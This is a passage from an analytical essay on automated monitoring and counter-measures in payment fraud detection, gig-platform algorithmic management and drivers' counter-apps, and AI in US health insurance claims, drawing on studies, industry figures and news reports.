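*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to accept and which to send to investigators. The system combines the scores from several existing risk-scoring modules into a single probability of fraud. Each module has a weight, which the system changes whenever Amazon learns whether an order was honest.

The update is new weight = old weight + aK(z − y), where y is the probability of fraud that the system gave the order, and z is 1 if the order turned out to be fraudulent and 0 if it was honest. K is larger when the system is less certain about the weights, and it also depends on the scores that the modules gave the order. For a given a and K, the weights change more when the outcome is further from the prediction. Suppose y is 0.2, a is 1 and K is 0.5 for one module. That module's weight rises by 0.5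 × 0.8 = 0.4 if the order was fraudulent and falls by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if it was honest.

The multiplier a depends on the age of the order and controls how quickly the system forgets. When a = 1, the system uses the standard update. When a is above 2, it also raises the system's uncertainty about its weights, so old orders count for less and new ones for more.

FraudFox also adjusts for how fraudsters respond to its past decisions. Butler and colleagues observe that fraudsters test a system for gaps, and that their orders then tend to cluster just on the accepted side of the line between accepting and investigating. So the system makes an order's influence on the weights shrink exponentially with its distance from that line. This is sensible, though unusual orders from honest customers presumably end up near the line too.

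Butler and colleagues set the threshold for investigating an order by comparing the expected profit from accepting it with the expected profit from investigating it. They reject the simpler rule of multiplying an order's price by its probability of fraud and investigating if the result is high, because it would send almost every expensive order to an investigator and delay many honest customers.

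Let v be the order's price, s its probability of fraud, m the profit margin, d the share of the price lost if the order is fraudulent, c the cost of an investigation, and f the cost to the company of annoying an honest customer. Accepting the order earns vm(1 − s) − vds on average. Investigating it costs c + f(1 − s) on average. Accepting is better when s is below (c + f + vm)/(v(m + d) + f).

The next table shows this limit for a margin of 10%, a loss of 90% and an investigation cost of $5, all invented.

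| Price of the order | Limit if annoying an honest customer costs $20 | Limit if it costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 43% | 73% |
| $500 | 14% | 26% |
| $2,000 | 11% | 15% |

With a cost of $20, an order for $500 goes to an investigator once its probability of fraud passes 14%. If the scores are accurate, about six in seven of the customers just over that line are honest. Many false alarms are therefore a result of the company's deliberate choice, since investigating them all is cheaper than letting the seventh order through. The company investigates fewer honest people if it puts a higher price on annoying them. (The formula also assumes that the company earns nothing from an honest order it investigates, which is too pessimistic if the customer is willing to wait.)

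The number of investigators is also limited, and it changes. FraudFox therefore prepares many versions of its model in advance and records how many investigations each would require and how much fraud it would catch per investigation. It discards any version that another beats on both counts. If Amazon loses a team of investigators, managers can switch to a version that needs fewer investigations without designing a new system.

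Butler and colleagues report a "visible" reduction in losses after Amazon introduced FraudFox. They show a smoothed chart of missed fraud with and without the system, but don't state the size of the reduction. They also ran an artificial test with two modules, one nearly perfect and one nearly useless, which swapped roles partway through. FraudFox recovered from the swap, and did so faster when it gradually gave less weight to old orders. A model with fixed weights never recovered.

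This is evidence that reweighting works, but not of how well it works. Nobody was trying to beat the system in the artificial test, and the chart of real losses doesn't show whether honest customers faced more checks or fewer. Amazon has good reasons to hide the details from thieves, but without those details outsiders can't judge the system.

### Where the fraud went

A monitor can keep up with fraud on one kind of payment but fall behind on another. Displacement happens when unwanted activity moves to a less guarded channel, and there are two well-known examples in payments.

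The first followed the introduction of chip cards. Criminals could copy the data on a card's magnetic stripe and make a working duplicate, but a chip is much harder to copy. UK Finance credits chips with a fall in counterfeit-card fraud since 2008. Losses from counterfeit British cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. Fraud with stolen card details, which needs no physical card, cost £423.5 million in 2025 and made up 71% of card fraud losses.

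People also began to buy far more online over the same years, so online fraud would have grown even if nobody had switched to it from making fake cards. The British figures since 2016 can't separate this effect from counterfeiters moving online. Fraud with stolen details already accounted for 70% of card fraud losses in 2016 and counterfeits for only 6%, so most of any large shift had already happened.

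More recent European figures suggest that growth in online trade is only part of the explanation, because fraud doesn't simply follow spending. Between early 2022 and late 2024, the remote share of card spending rose from 22% to 28%, according to the EBA and ECB, while the remote share of card fraud was 83% at both ends of the period. But three years of data from long after chips were introduced can't settle what happened when they were new.

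The location of counterfeit card fraud is better evidence of displacement. UK Finance says criminals typically use counterfeit British cards abroad, in countries that have not yet upgraded to chips, and growth in online trade can't explain that. Chip cards therefore probably did displace fraud, but these figures don't show how much of today's online fraud is a result.

The second example followed a change in European law, which since 2020 has required payment companies to use strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. This means asking for two independent kinds of proof, such as a password and a code on the customer's phone. Someone who has stolen only a card number can't provide both. In 2024, fraud rates for card payments within the EEA were twice as high without strong authentication as with it. When the payee's bank was outside the EEA, where the rule may not apply,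 the rate was about seventeen times that for domestic payments.

However, a deceived customer can pass every check because they really are making the payment. Fraud that involved manipulating the payer rose from 57% of the value of credit-transfer fraud in early 2022 to 76% in late 2024. The annual figures imply that its cost also rose, from about €1.3 billion in 2023 to €1.9 billion in 2024, while all other credit-transfer fraud fell slightly.

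When it announced the figures, the EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still works against the frauds it was designed for, but criminals are adapting. That seems right, though the comparable data begin two years after the rule did, so they show that the trend continued but not how it started. Social networks have also made it easier to find and groom victims, and might have increased this kind of fraud even without the rule.

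Displacement also changed who pays. In 2024, customers bore 38% of the losses from card fraud in the EEA but about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers. A bank that pushes thieves from card fraud to deceiving customers may therefore save money while its customers lose more. Britain has tried to correct this by requiring payment companies to reimburse many scam victims. UK Finance reports that in the scheme's first year, victims got back 88% of the losses it covered.

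British data show further displacement, from one type of scam to another. Many banks now check that the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. This helps when a criminal poses as a solicitor or a supplier and sends new account details. Losses to these scams have fallen, and in 2025 losses to three of the four types were at their lowest since 2020. But the check does little for a customer who believes in a fake investment and wants to pay the person behind it. Losses to investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million.

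UK Finance now describes fraud as increasingly a problem of protecting customers, not only of monitoring devices and transactions. A bank can look for signs that somebody is manipulating a customer, but to act on them it has to question a payment the customer wants to make. This makes false alarms more intrusive. A customer can confirm a card purchase by pressing a button, but may have to tell a stranger at the bank why they are sending money to a new partner or a builder.

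Exemptions from checks also give fraudsters an opening. European rules let payment companies skip strong authentication for remote payments that their monitors classify as low-risk, and the EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters target commonly used exemptions like this one. In late 2024 the fraud rate on card payments with this exemption was about 0.08%, slightly below the 0.091% for all remote card payments that year. The comparison is rough because the second figure includes riskier payments to countries outside the EEA. Still, it suggests that the exempted payments, though easier for customers, are not especially safe.

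### Training against opponents that learn

Lunghi and colleagues found in simulations that attackers who learn can defeat fixed detectors. One possible remedy is to build such attackers in the laboratory and train the detector on them before real ones appear.

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested this on covert political campaigns, using records of 20 state-backed campaigns that Twitter had removed. Simulated accounts learned to imitate the accounts in those campaigns, choosing the emotion, type and timing of each post, and a language model wrote the text. A detector read each account's history post by post and decided whether to flag the account, clear it or wait for more posts.

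The accounts and the detector then took turns learning from each other. Tian and Rizoiu repeated this with accounts that had different starting habits and aims, such as avoiding detection, attracting reactions or both. They ranked the resulting accounts by how often detectors missed them, then trained a final detector on them, from the easiest to detect to the hardest.

In the most demanding test, each detector was frozen and three kinds of new account were trained to evade it. The table shows each detector's highest miss rate across the three kinds.

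| How the detector was trained | Worst miss rate |
|---|---|
| On past campaigns only | 0.81 |
| Against one kind of adaptive account | 0.64 |
| Against all kinds, in random order | 0.37 |
| Against all kinds, from easiest to hardest | 0.23 |

In an earlier test against adaptive accounts, the best detector wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary users, compared with 12% for the detector trained only on past campaigns, so it didn't achieve its result by flagging everyone. The detector in the second row of the table missed 31% of new accounts that started like the ones it had trained against, but 41% and 64% of the two kinds that started differently. A defender who prepares for one opponent may therefore gain little protection against another.

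Accounts that learned only to attract reactions mostly became easier to catch, because they took up the rapid, emotional reposting that had led Twitter to remove the original campaigns. An account can't attract an audience while looking entirely ordinary. Thieves face a similar trade-off, because small, ordinary-looking payments get less money out.

That general lesson probably carries over to payments, and so does the advantage of training against varied opponents. The numbers don't carry over, because half the accounts in the main tests belonged to covert campaigns, whereas one card payment in 6,500 is fraudulent. With the best detector's error rates, a payment monitor would flag about 100,000 honest payments in every million and catch about 119 frauds, or roughly 840 false alarms for each fraud caught. No bank could operate with that many false alarms. A payment monitor needs a far lower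 false-alarm rate, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain at that rate.

The simulated accounts were also freer than real opponents in some ways and more limited in others. They had 100 rounds of training against a frozen detector, whereas a bank can update its monitor during an attack and block a stolen card after a failed attempt, which limits how much a thief can practise. But the accounts could change only a few features of their posts, while a thief can switch to telephoning the customer. They also faced a detector that could read many posts before deciding, while a bank often has less than a second.

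### Forged evidence and honest bots

Insurers face the same problem with different evidence. A claim often rests on photographs, repair bills and a description of what happened, and AI tools can now produce all three in minutes. Someone can now send in a convincing photograph of a dent without having a dented car or any skill at editing pictures. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection, describe a similar change in banking in a foreword to UK Finance's report. They say criminals use deepfakes when opening accounts and feed false selfies into identity checks.

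Insurers find it harder than banks to learn from their mistakes. The owner of a stolen card has a reason to complain, but nobody complains when an insurer pays a forged claim. The insurer may therefore record the claim as honest and train its monitor on that error. An insurer's count of AI-made claims also includes only those it has noticed, so the count could rise because more people are forging claims or only because the insurer has got better at spotting them.

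Stricter checks on photographs would also affect honest claimants, some of whom use AI tools to sharpen a dark picture or tidy up a letter. A detector that checks only for traces of AI would wrongly flag them as forgers. Asking for the original file or sending someone to inspect the damage is more reliable, but it is more expensive and makes a customer with a flooded kitchen wait longer.

Customers' own agents are a newer problem for banks and shops. Monitors rely partly on how a person behaves, since a thief with the right password may still type or move around a page differently from the account's owner. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin recommend using such signals more. But when a customer asks an agent to do the shopping, the record no longer shows the customer's habits. The agent may connect from a data centre, fill in the form almost instantly and buy from an unfamiliar shop at three in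 the morning, much as a thief's bot would.

Suppose agents make 1% of the million card payments in the earlier example, or 10,000, and the monitor flags a tenth of them. That adds about 1,000 false alarms and doubles the total, even though fraud hasn't increased. Retraining the monitor to accept the agents' behaviour would reduce the false alarms, but it would also make thieves' bots harder to detect. It would help if agents could prove whom they act for, but many don't yet identify themselves as agents at all. Even with that proof, the bank would need to know that the customer wanted this purchase and that nobody had tricked the agent into making it.

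### How far monitors have kept up

Measured by money lost, monitors have more than kept up with card theft. Fraud on British cards fell from 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025, according to UK Finance. Total losses fell slightly, from £618 million to £595 million, although people spent much more by card. Banks also say they stopped 69% of attempted card fraud by value in 2025, up from 61% in 2016. That percentage is weaker evidence because banks decide what counts as attempted fraud. If a bank wrongly counts an honest payment as fraud it stopped, its record improves.

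However, cases of card fraud more than doubled over the same period, from 1.8 million to 3.8 million. Criminals have moved to smaller thefts, and the average loss on a remote purchase fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance attributes this partly to one-time passcodes, which criminals now often trick customers into revealing. Banks refund almost all of these losses, but twice as many people have to notice the theft, report it and replace a card.

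Monitors have done worse against deception. British losses to scams in which customers made the payment themselves rose by 19% in 2025, to £576 million, while losses to all other payment fraud fell by 5%. Adams (2026) reports in *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found* that the payment company Adyen sees a similar pattern. Adyen thinks an overall decline in payment crime hides a shift towards AI and misuse by customers themselves, which is hard to spot. The problem remains small for the economy as a whole, since fraud took about 0.002% of the value of payments in the EEA in each year from 2022 to 2024.

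This contest is still going on, but it hasn't run out of control. Criminals have kept finding new weak spots, as Li said they would, while the monitors have kept card payments usable and fraud losses affordable. The contest over spam has had much the same result.

The harm to honest people is harder to judge. UK Finance says that the industry has added hurdles for criminals "without creating friction for consumers", but gives no count of honest payments stopped. Its claim is unlikely to be true, because fraud is so rare that even an accurate monitor will flag many honest payments. Companies also have an incentive to undercount this harm. In FraudFox's formula, the cost of a false alarm is what the company loses by annoying a customer. A missed flight caused by a refused payment counts only to the extent that the customer takes their business elsewhere. Regulators could help by requiring banks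 to report how many honest payments they stop, estimated by fully investigating a small random sample of flagged payments.

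## Gig workers' software against platform algorithms

A driver whose account a ride-hailing company wrongly closes may lose most of their income that day, whereas a customer whose bank wrongly refuses a payment can usually try another card. The company's software also assigns every job and sets its pay, and drivers and couriers can rarely see how. Some of them now use counter-agents, so this contest tests how much such software can help the weaker side.

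### How an app manages people

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) defines algorithmic management as delegating a manager's functions to algorithms. On a ride-hailing platform, software does most of what a dispatcher and a supervisor would do. It tracks the location of each driver's phone, and when a passenger requests a ride, it picks a driver, calculates the pay and sends an offer. According to The Hustle's *The third-party apps Uber and Lyft are trying to kill*, the driver typically has about 15 seconds to consider the distance, trip length, pay and passenger's rating. If the driver declines, the software can offer the trip to someone else. Passengers rate drivers afterwards, and the company uses ratings, complaints and automated checks to decide who can keep working.

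Drivers see the offer but not the reasons for it. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) held a workshop with 15 British Uber drivers, some of whom suspected that turning down trips made the software send them fewer. One described wondering, after two refusals, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" and feeling pushed to accept the next trip whether it suited or not. This suspicion can push drivers to accept trips even if Uber doesn't penalise refusals.

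Workers may not know that software is making the decisions. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers in India and 21 other people involved in the industry. The workers used the app all day but believed that people at the company controlled who got which order. They also had theories about who was favoured, such as newcomers or people who worked longer hours. When something went wrong, they mostly used a chat service, which handled penalties and closed accounts poorly.

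### What 1.5 million trips showed about pay

Uber used to pay its British drivers by time and distance, and kept a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and across the country by that summer. Under dynamic pricing, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. Both depend on the place, the time, the chance that the passenger or driver will cancel, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

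Binns and colleagues studied the effects using drivers' legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, made the requests for 258 drivers, who contributed records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers pieced the trips together from about 40 files per driver, matching payments to journeys by time because the files had no common trip number.

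In calculating hourly pay, Uber counts only the time a driver spends with a passenger or on the way to one. A British employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and waiting. After adjustment for inflation, average hourly pay in the year after dynamic pricing was introduced was 3% lower on Uber's definition, at £35.91 compared with £37.01. On the tribunal's definition it was 14% lower, at £19.06 compared with £22.20. None of these figures deducts fuel, insurance or repairs.

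The gap between those two falls suggests that most of the loss came from drivers spending more time waiting. The figures imply that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on paid driving in the year before the change and 53% in the year after. Uber doesn't pay drivers for waiting, so it costs the company nothing to have more of them logged in than it needs, and the extra drivers mean passengers get a car sooner.

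Binns and colleagues also found that Uber's average share of the fare was still 25%, as the company said. But the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. Both can be true because Uber now takes a larger share of expensive trips. Suppose a driver makes one trip with a £10 fare and another with a £40 fare. At a flat 25%, Uber keeps £12.50. If it keeps 10% of the first fare and 40% of the second, its average share per trip is still 25%, but it keeps £17.

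Not everybody lost. Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

Drivers' experience may also have lost some of its value. Binns and colleagues trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 details about it, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on those from 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, far worse than guessing the average. The researchers take this as a sign that dynamic pricing disrupted old patterns. However, a model trained on 2017 still scored 0.79 on 2023, so something else, such as a change in how Uber recorded the data, may explain part of the drop. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, so the new patterns can be learned, at least by software with many drivers' records.

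These results come from volunteers, who may have had more trouble with Uber than most drivers. Binns and colleagues also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes, such as the large number of new drivers that workshop participants complained about. The study is good evidence that drivers' pay got worse, but weaker evidence that dynamic pricing was the cause.

### Checking the company's figures

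Drivers first responded without software. They exchanged tips in online forums, and some asked passengers what they had paid. One driver who earned £32 for a trip learned that the passenger had paid £64. Uber then banned drivers from asking.

Drivers in some places have also logged off together to make the platform's software detect a shortage and raise prices, then logged back on. This works best when drivers' pay rises automatically with fares, which it does not under dynamic pricing. It also requires trust among people who compete for the same jobs. *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (De Jong, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) notes that many gig workers hesitate to share their earnings and methods because they fear helping competitors or provoking the platform.

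Data tools partly avoid this problem by pooling workers' records without requiring them to reveal their methods to one another. Binns and colleagues took inspiration from the Shipt Calculator, which workers for the American delivery company Shipt used to track their pay and share the totals. FairFare collects American drivers' records to estimate how much of each fare Uber keeps. Such tools give workers evidence about the platform for a campaign, a negotiation or a court case, but don't help them decide whether to accept the trip on the screen.

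They also depend on what the platform records. In February 2022 the fare field in the data Uber gave its British drivers stopped showing the passenger's fare, and it became usable again only a year later. Binns and colleagues therefore couldn't calculate Uber's share for the year just before dynamic pricing. Uber may have had an innocent reason for the change, which coincided with new payment arrangements it made after losing a Supreme Court case. Around the end of 2024 Uber began to show drivers its average share for each week, but not for each trip. As the £10 and £40 trips show, an average can hide Uber's share of individual trips, which is what drivers most want to see.

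### Judging an offer in 15 seconds

GigU, Mystro and Maxymo are rule-based counter-agents that help a driver judge an offer in those 15 seconds. They can use the phone's accessibility features, which exist mainly for people with disabilities, to read the offer on the screen and display advice on top of it. Suppose a trip pays £9, covers 6 miles and takes 25 minutes, including the drive to the passenger. Few people could work out in traffic that this comes to £21.60 an hour and £1.50 a mile, but the app could show both figures and mark the offer as good or bad by standards the driver has set.

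The Hustle reports that such apps cost about $5 to $19 a month. Some can also combine offers from Uber and its main American rival, Lyft, and accept or reject them automatically. This goes further than giving advice because the driver no longer sees every offer, and a passenger's request may go to several phones without anyone considering it.

Other bots take jobs from fellow workers. Some claim a job faster than a person can tap the screen. Others report a false location, so that a worker seems close to a busy pick-up point. The courier who is actually outside the restaurant loses the order, and the customer waits for somebody further away. A company's terms may ban both these tools, which deceive the platform, and apps that only read an offer and do a sum, which deceive nobody.

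All these tools run on the worker's own phone, much as an ad blocker runs in the reader's browser. Apple and Google decide what one app can read on another's screen, so either company could restrict these tools by changing the phone's software.

### Uber's dispute with StopClub

GigU began in Brazil as StopClub, whose app calculated what a trip would earn, kept a history of past trips and could refuse trips automatically. According to Mercado&Consumo's *Cade vai apurar práticas da Uber que restringem ferramentas*, StopClub said the app worked independently of Uber's systems and captured only what drivers could already see. Uber objected that capturing the screen shared its information improperly and led drivers to break their contracts. It sued to permanently end some of the app's functions and suggested that drivers uninstall it.

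Uber lost its lawsuit against GigU, The Hustle reports. GigU's own page, *Driving the Gig Economy's Dignity Revolution*, puts the appeals court vote at 3–1 and says press coverage of the case tripled GigU's revenue, which suggests that suing the maker of a counter-agent can advertise the product.

The victory didn't make the app safe for drivers to use. In 2024 a civil court in São Paulo rejected a claim by a driver whom Uber had removed. According to the summary in WageIndicator's *Judge rejects driver's claim against Uber* (2024), the court held that Uber needn't keep a driver who breaks its rules by refusing too many rides or endangering customers. A company may therefore be free to sell software that refuses trips, while the drivers who use it risk losing their accounts.

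StopClub also complained to Cade, Brazil's competition authority, that Uber was abusing its dominant position. Here the maker of the counter-agent was using competition law against the platform, unlike in Germany, where publishers had used it against the maker of an ad blocker. Uber replied that the dispute was private and had no effect on competition. Cade opened an inquiry on 15 January 2025. The next month it ordered Uber to supply data including the number of drivers it had banned since 2020 and the reasons, according to WageIndicator's *Uber Ordered to Provide Data on Operations and Driver Bans* (2025).

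Cade's investigators later closed the inquiry. In July 2026 a member of Cade's board moved to reopen it, Williams (2026) reported in *Brazil's Antitrust Body May Reopen a Probe Into Uber*. The board then agreed unanimously that Cade's Tribunal should review the case, according to MLex's *Brazil CADE Tribunal to examine two complaints against Uber* (2026). The Tribunal could then keep the inquiry closed or order a deeper investigation. A ruling against Uber could make access to the driver's screen a competition question that Uber's contracts with drivers couldn't settle.

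### Warnings in the United States

Before GigU launched in the United States in May 2025, Lyft had already blocked Mystro for several months, according to Gibbins, a contributor to the drivers' website The Rideshare Guy. More recently, Uber has sent Mystro letters accusing it of breaking Uber's terms and interfering in its relationships with drivers, according to Briefly's *Rideshare drivers use apps to help them judge*. Lyft has also warned drivers it caught using unauthorised apps that it might close their accounts.

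This threat can deter drivers even if the tools work and Lyft seldom carries it out. Suppose a driver earns $3,000 a month, and an app that costs $19 a month raises this by 10%, for a net gain of $281. If losing the account would cost three months' income, or $9,000, the app stops being worthwhile once the monthly chance of losing the account exceeds about 3%. A driver who doesn't know the real chance may well not risk it.

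### Reliability, safety and fraud

Uber mainly argues that automatic refusals make the service worse for everyone else. It told Mercado&Consumo about a driver in the city of Aracaju whose bot refused more than 1,100 trips in a day, an average of one about every 80 seconds over 24 hours. Uber said that over a thousand passengers may have waited longer as a result and that other drivers missed those offers.

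The example is less convincing than it looks. Uber says such bots refuse within hundredths of a second, which should delay a passenger less than a driver who takes 15 seconds to refuse. A refused trip would normally go to another driver, unless the passenger gives up. The driver in Aracaju is also an extreme case, and a calculator that leaves the decision to drivers can't produce a similar one.

Uber's argument is stronger when applied to many drivers at once. If nearly every driver in an area automatically refuses short trips, a passenger who needs one may not get a car. Uber could pay drivers more for short trips, but it would probably pass some of the cost on to passengers, and some of them couldn't afford it.

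Lyft also gives security as a reason. The Rideshare Guy reports that Lyft objected to drivers sharing their login details and told them to remove devices they didn't recognise from their accounts. This is a good reason to distrust an app that logs in as the driver, because its maker could see private information or have the password stolen. It applies less to software that only reads the screen, though that software could also record private information. A platform could give drivers the same calculation without the risk by showing the hourly and per-mile pay itself.

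Fraud is the platforms' best argument for checking identities and locations. Passengers rely on the company to send the person whose background it checked, and a driver who rents an account to a stranger defeats that check. False locations mislead customers and cheat other workers. A company has good reason to act against both kinds of fraud, even if it also profits from what its drivers don't know about their pay.

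### Whether choosy drivers earn more

Mystro and GigU claim to raise drivers' earnings by up to 30%. The Rideshare Guy cites research that puts the gain from such tools at 10–15%, but its founder advises Mystro. No independent study appears to have compared similar drivers with and without these apps. Drivers who pay for an app may be keener or more experienced than others, in which case they would earn more even without it.

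The nearest independent evidence is about drivers refusing trips, with or without an app. Binns and colleagues found that drivers whose pay didn't fall under dynamic pricing accepted slightly more of their offers than drivers whose pay did. This doesn't suggest that refusing more trips raises pay, but it doesn't prove that refusing lowers pay either, because drivers who get better offers have less reason to refuse them.

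Even a real gain for one driver might not be a gain for all of them. Suppose 100 drivers can each make two trips an hour, and each hour passengers request 100 trips paying £10 and 100 paying £6. Some drivers get an app that finds them £10 trips without extra waiting and refuses the rest.

| Drivers with the app | Their hourly pay | Other drivers' hourly pay | Trips nobody takes |
|---|---|---|---|
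| 0 | – | £16.00 | 0 |
| 10 | £20.00 | £15.56 | 0 |
| 50 | £20.00 | £12.00 | 0 |
| 100 | £10.00 | – | 100 |

The first ten drivers to use the app gain £4 an hour, and the other drivers hardly notice. With 50 users, the others get only poor trips and have a strong incentive to get the app. Until everybody has it, the app only moves money between drivers. Once everybody does, drivers spend half their time idle and earn less than they did before anybody had it.

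Drivers as a group gain if the company responds by paying more. If it raised the pay for poor trips to £8 and drivers accepted them all, every driver would earn £18. But a driver with nothing to do is better off taking a £6 trip than refusing it, so the company can often wait for someone to accept. This is easier when more drivers are logged in and waiting, and Binns and colleagues found that waiting had increased. The company could also use drivers' refusals to work out the lowest pay they will accept, and offer just above it.

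An app could help drivers hold out by setting the same minimum for thousands of them. This might be illegal in the United States, because platforms treat drivers as independent contractors and, as de Jong and colleagues point out, competition law restricts collective bargaining by contractors. Laws in Massachusetts, California and now Illinois that let drivers form unions offer a safer route. A union that used a good calculator might help the average driver more than the calculator alone, since it could negotiate the pay for trips that everybody refuses.

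### Offices and warehouses

Employees in conventional workplaces face similar monitoring but have fewer agents to use against it. Cheon and Erickson studied Amazon's warehouses for two years and interviewed 16 workers. Amazon tracks work there with handheld devices and with barcodes on products and workers' badges, and compares each person's pace with a required rate. The records often differ from the work people have done, so managers have to correct them.

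Workers adjust how they work to suit the tracking system, using what they call "tricks". Cheon and Erickson relate these to the older idea of work games. In a factory that the sociologist Michael Burawoy studied, workers made a game of beating their quotas, which relieved their boredom and raised the owner's output. An earnings app could similarly benefit both the worker and the platform if it makes a badly paid job just good enough to keep. But a warehouse worker can't easily install anything on the employer's scanner, and a supervisor is usually nearby.

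Platforms for freelancers may record keystrokes and take timed screenshots of people's work, according to de Jong and colleagues. The best-known tool for countering such monitoring is the mouse jiggler, a device or program that moves the cursor so that the computer seems to be in use. This plainly games the monitoring, but computer activity is a poor measure of work anyway, because someone who spends an hour reading a printed contract looks idle.

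### Checks that catch the wrong people

Platforms check workers' faces and locations whether or not the workers use any tools. Kumar and Narayanan report that Indian platforms use selfie verification and location tracking to prevent fraud, and that people in the industry also described companies removing workers without due process. Each check relies on a proxy. A new phone, for instance, can mean that a stranger is using the account or that the driver has replaced an old phone.

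Gregory Hardin, a highly rated driver in Illinois, lost access to Uber two weeks after buying an iPhone. Hardin says the company had flagged the account for a login from another device. *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports Hardin's case along with city data from Chicago, where ride-hailing companies removed more than 30,000 drivers and reinstated fewer than 4% of them.

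The reinstatement rate may be low because the companies were right about most of these drivers, or because many never appealed. It covers everybody the companies removed, so it doesn't give the success rate of appeals. A New York survey comes closer to that. It covered 341 drivers whose accounts had been closed, more than two-thirds of them without notice, according to Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers*. Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices* reports that nearly all had tried to appeal, but over 90% were still locked out. The true success rate is probably higher, because an organisation that campaigns for drivers helped to run the survey, and drivers who quickly got their accounts back had less reason to answer it.

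Losing an account can severely harm an honest worker. One courier, McDougall, had completed 1,720 deliveries through Uber over more than three years when the company closed the account. McDougall appealed immediately, but Uber took three months to reply that the activity "was fraudulent". McDougall had only one other platform to rely on, and earnings fell to $500 in a good week, according to The Star's *They were deactivated from delivering. Their finances were devastated* (2025). Futurism reports a survey in which close to two-thirds of removed drivers had fallen behind on bills and 14% faced losing their homes.

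None of these figures separates drivers who used bots from drivers who didn't, or shows how many removals were mistakes, so they can't show how much of the harm comes from the contest between platforms and drivers' software. But a platform that tightens its checks to catch bots and rented accounts will probably catch more people like Hardin too. The platform loses little if other drivers are waiting to replace them.

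### Appeals and the rules around them

In a policy for Colorado, Uber (2025) promises that manual reviews "will always play a role" in its decisions and that it will warn drivers whenever possible, with exceptions for matters such as safety. Some exceptions are necessary, since a company shouldn't give two weeks' notice to a driver whom a passenger has credibly accused of assault. But when the only concern is a new phone, a platform could ask for another selfie before it stops the driver from working.

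An appeal is also hard to write without knowing the accusation. In the survey that Futurism reports, 15% of drivers received no reason. Even good software for drafting appeals would be of little use to them, because they couldn't tell it what to rebut.

Lawmakers have begun to set minimum standards for deactivations. New York City's new rules require a valid reason, typically 14 days' notice for less serious matters, and an independent appeals process, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Uber's NEW Deactivation Policies*. In August 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law that is a step towards an appeals process there. California's Proposition 22 already requires one, but a group representing about 20,000 workers sued Uber in April 2026, alleging that it had failed to provide it. Uber called the lawsuit a "stunt", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rideshare drivers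 sue Uber for deactivations without appeal*.

Platforms adapt to laws as well as to counter-agents. New York City requires ride-hailing companies to pay drivers for the time between trips. Uber and Lyft responded by locking drivers out of their apps, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander & Taxi Workers Alliance Demand an End* (2024), which accuses them of exploiting a loophole. Locked-out drivers are still waiting for work, but that time is no longer included in the hours used to set driver pay, which is the same kind of gaming that platforms accuse drivers of. In London, where Uber doesn't pay for waiting time, drivers complain instead that the company lets too many of them log in.

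## Health insurance claims and who pays when both sides automate

The main opponents in American health insurance are hospitals and insurers. They are more evenly matched than a courier disputing a closed account with a much larger company, because both are large organisations that can buy the same AI models. Patients help pay for both sides' software, though they rarely know what it is.

### From request to appeal

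American doctors need the insurer's advance approval, known as prior authorisation, for some treatments. After the treatment, the hospital or medical practice (the provider) translates what it did into standard codes and sends them to the insurer as a claim. The insurer pays the claim or denies some or all of it. After a denial, the provider can correct the claim and send it again, appeal, or give up the money. Patients then get a bill for whatever they still owe. *Fragmented Insurance and Billing Frictions* (League, Shepard and Wagner, 2026) cites estimates that insurers deny between 12% and 20% of claims nationally.

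The codes determine how much the provider earns. Office visits have five levels, and a more complex visit pays more. For a hospital stay, the insurer usually pays a fixed amount that depends on the main diagnosis or operation and on any complications. Recording a second diagnosis, such as anaemia after surgery, can move the stay into a higher-paying category even if nobody treated the anaemia.

Both sides now have software for most of these steps. Most tools that write text are language models, while many that check claims use fixed rules or models trained on past decisions.

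| Step | Software for providers and patients | Software for insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | Fills in forms and argues for the treatment | Sorts requests and compares them with coverage rules |
| Notes and codes | Writes up the visit and suggests codes | – |
| Claim | Looks for errors before sending | Flags claims and lowers or rejects codes |
| Appeal | Picks denials to challenge and drafts letters | Drafts explanations of denials |

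A 2024 survey of large health insurers by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners found that 37% used AI for prior authorisation and 44% for deciding claims, according to *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026). Among 120 American health systems (groups of hospitals and clinics), 75% now use at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026). HealthLeaders reports that only 19% have software that prepares appeals on medical grounds, up from 15%.

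Providers seem to be spending more on AI than insurers. Roy and S K of Reuters cite an estimate that providers accounted for nearly $1.3 billion of the $1.4 billion spent on healthcare AI in 2025, and insurers for about $50 million. The estimate probably leaves out much of what insurers build for themselves. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, hopes to invest almost $1.5 billion in AI in 2026.

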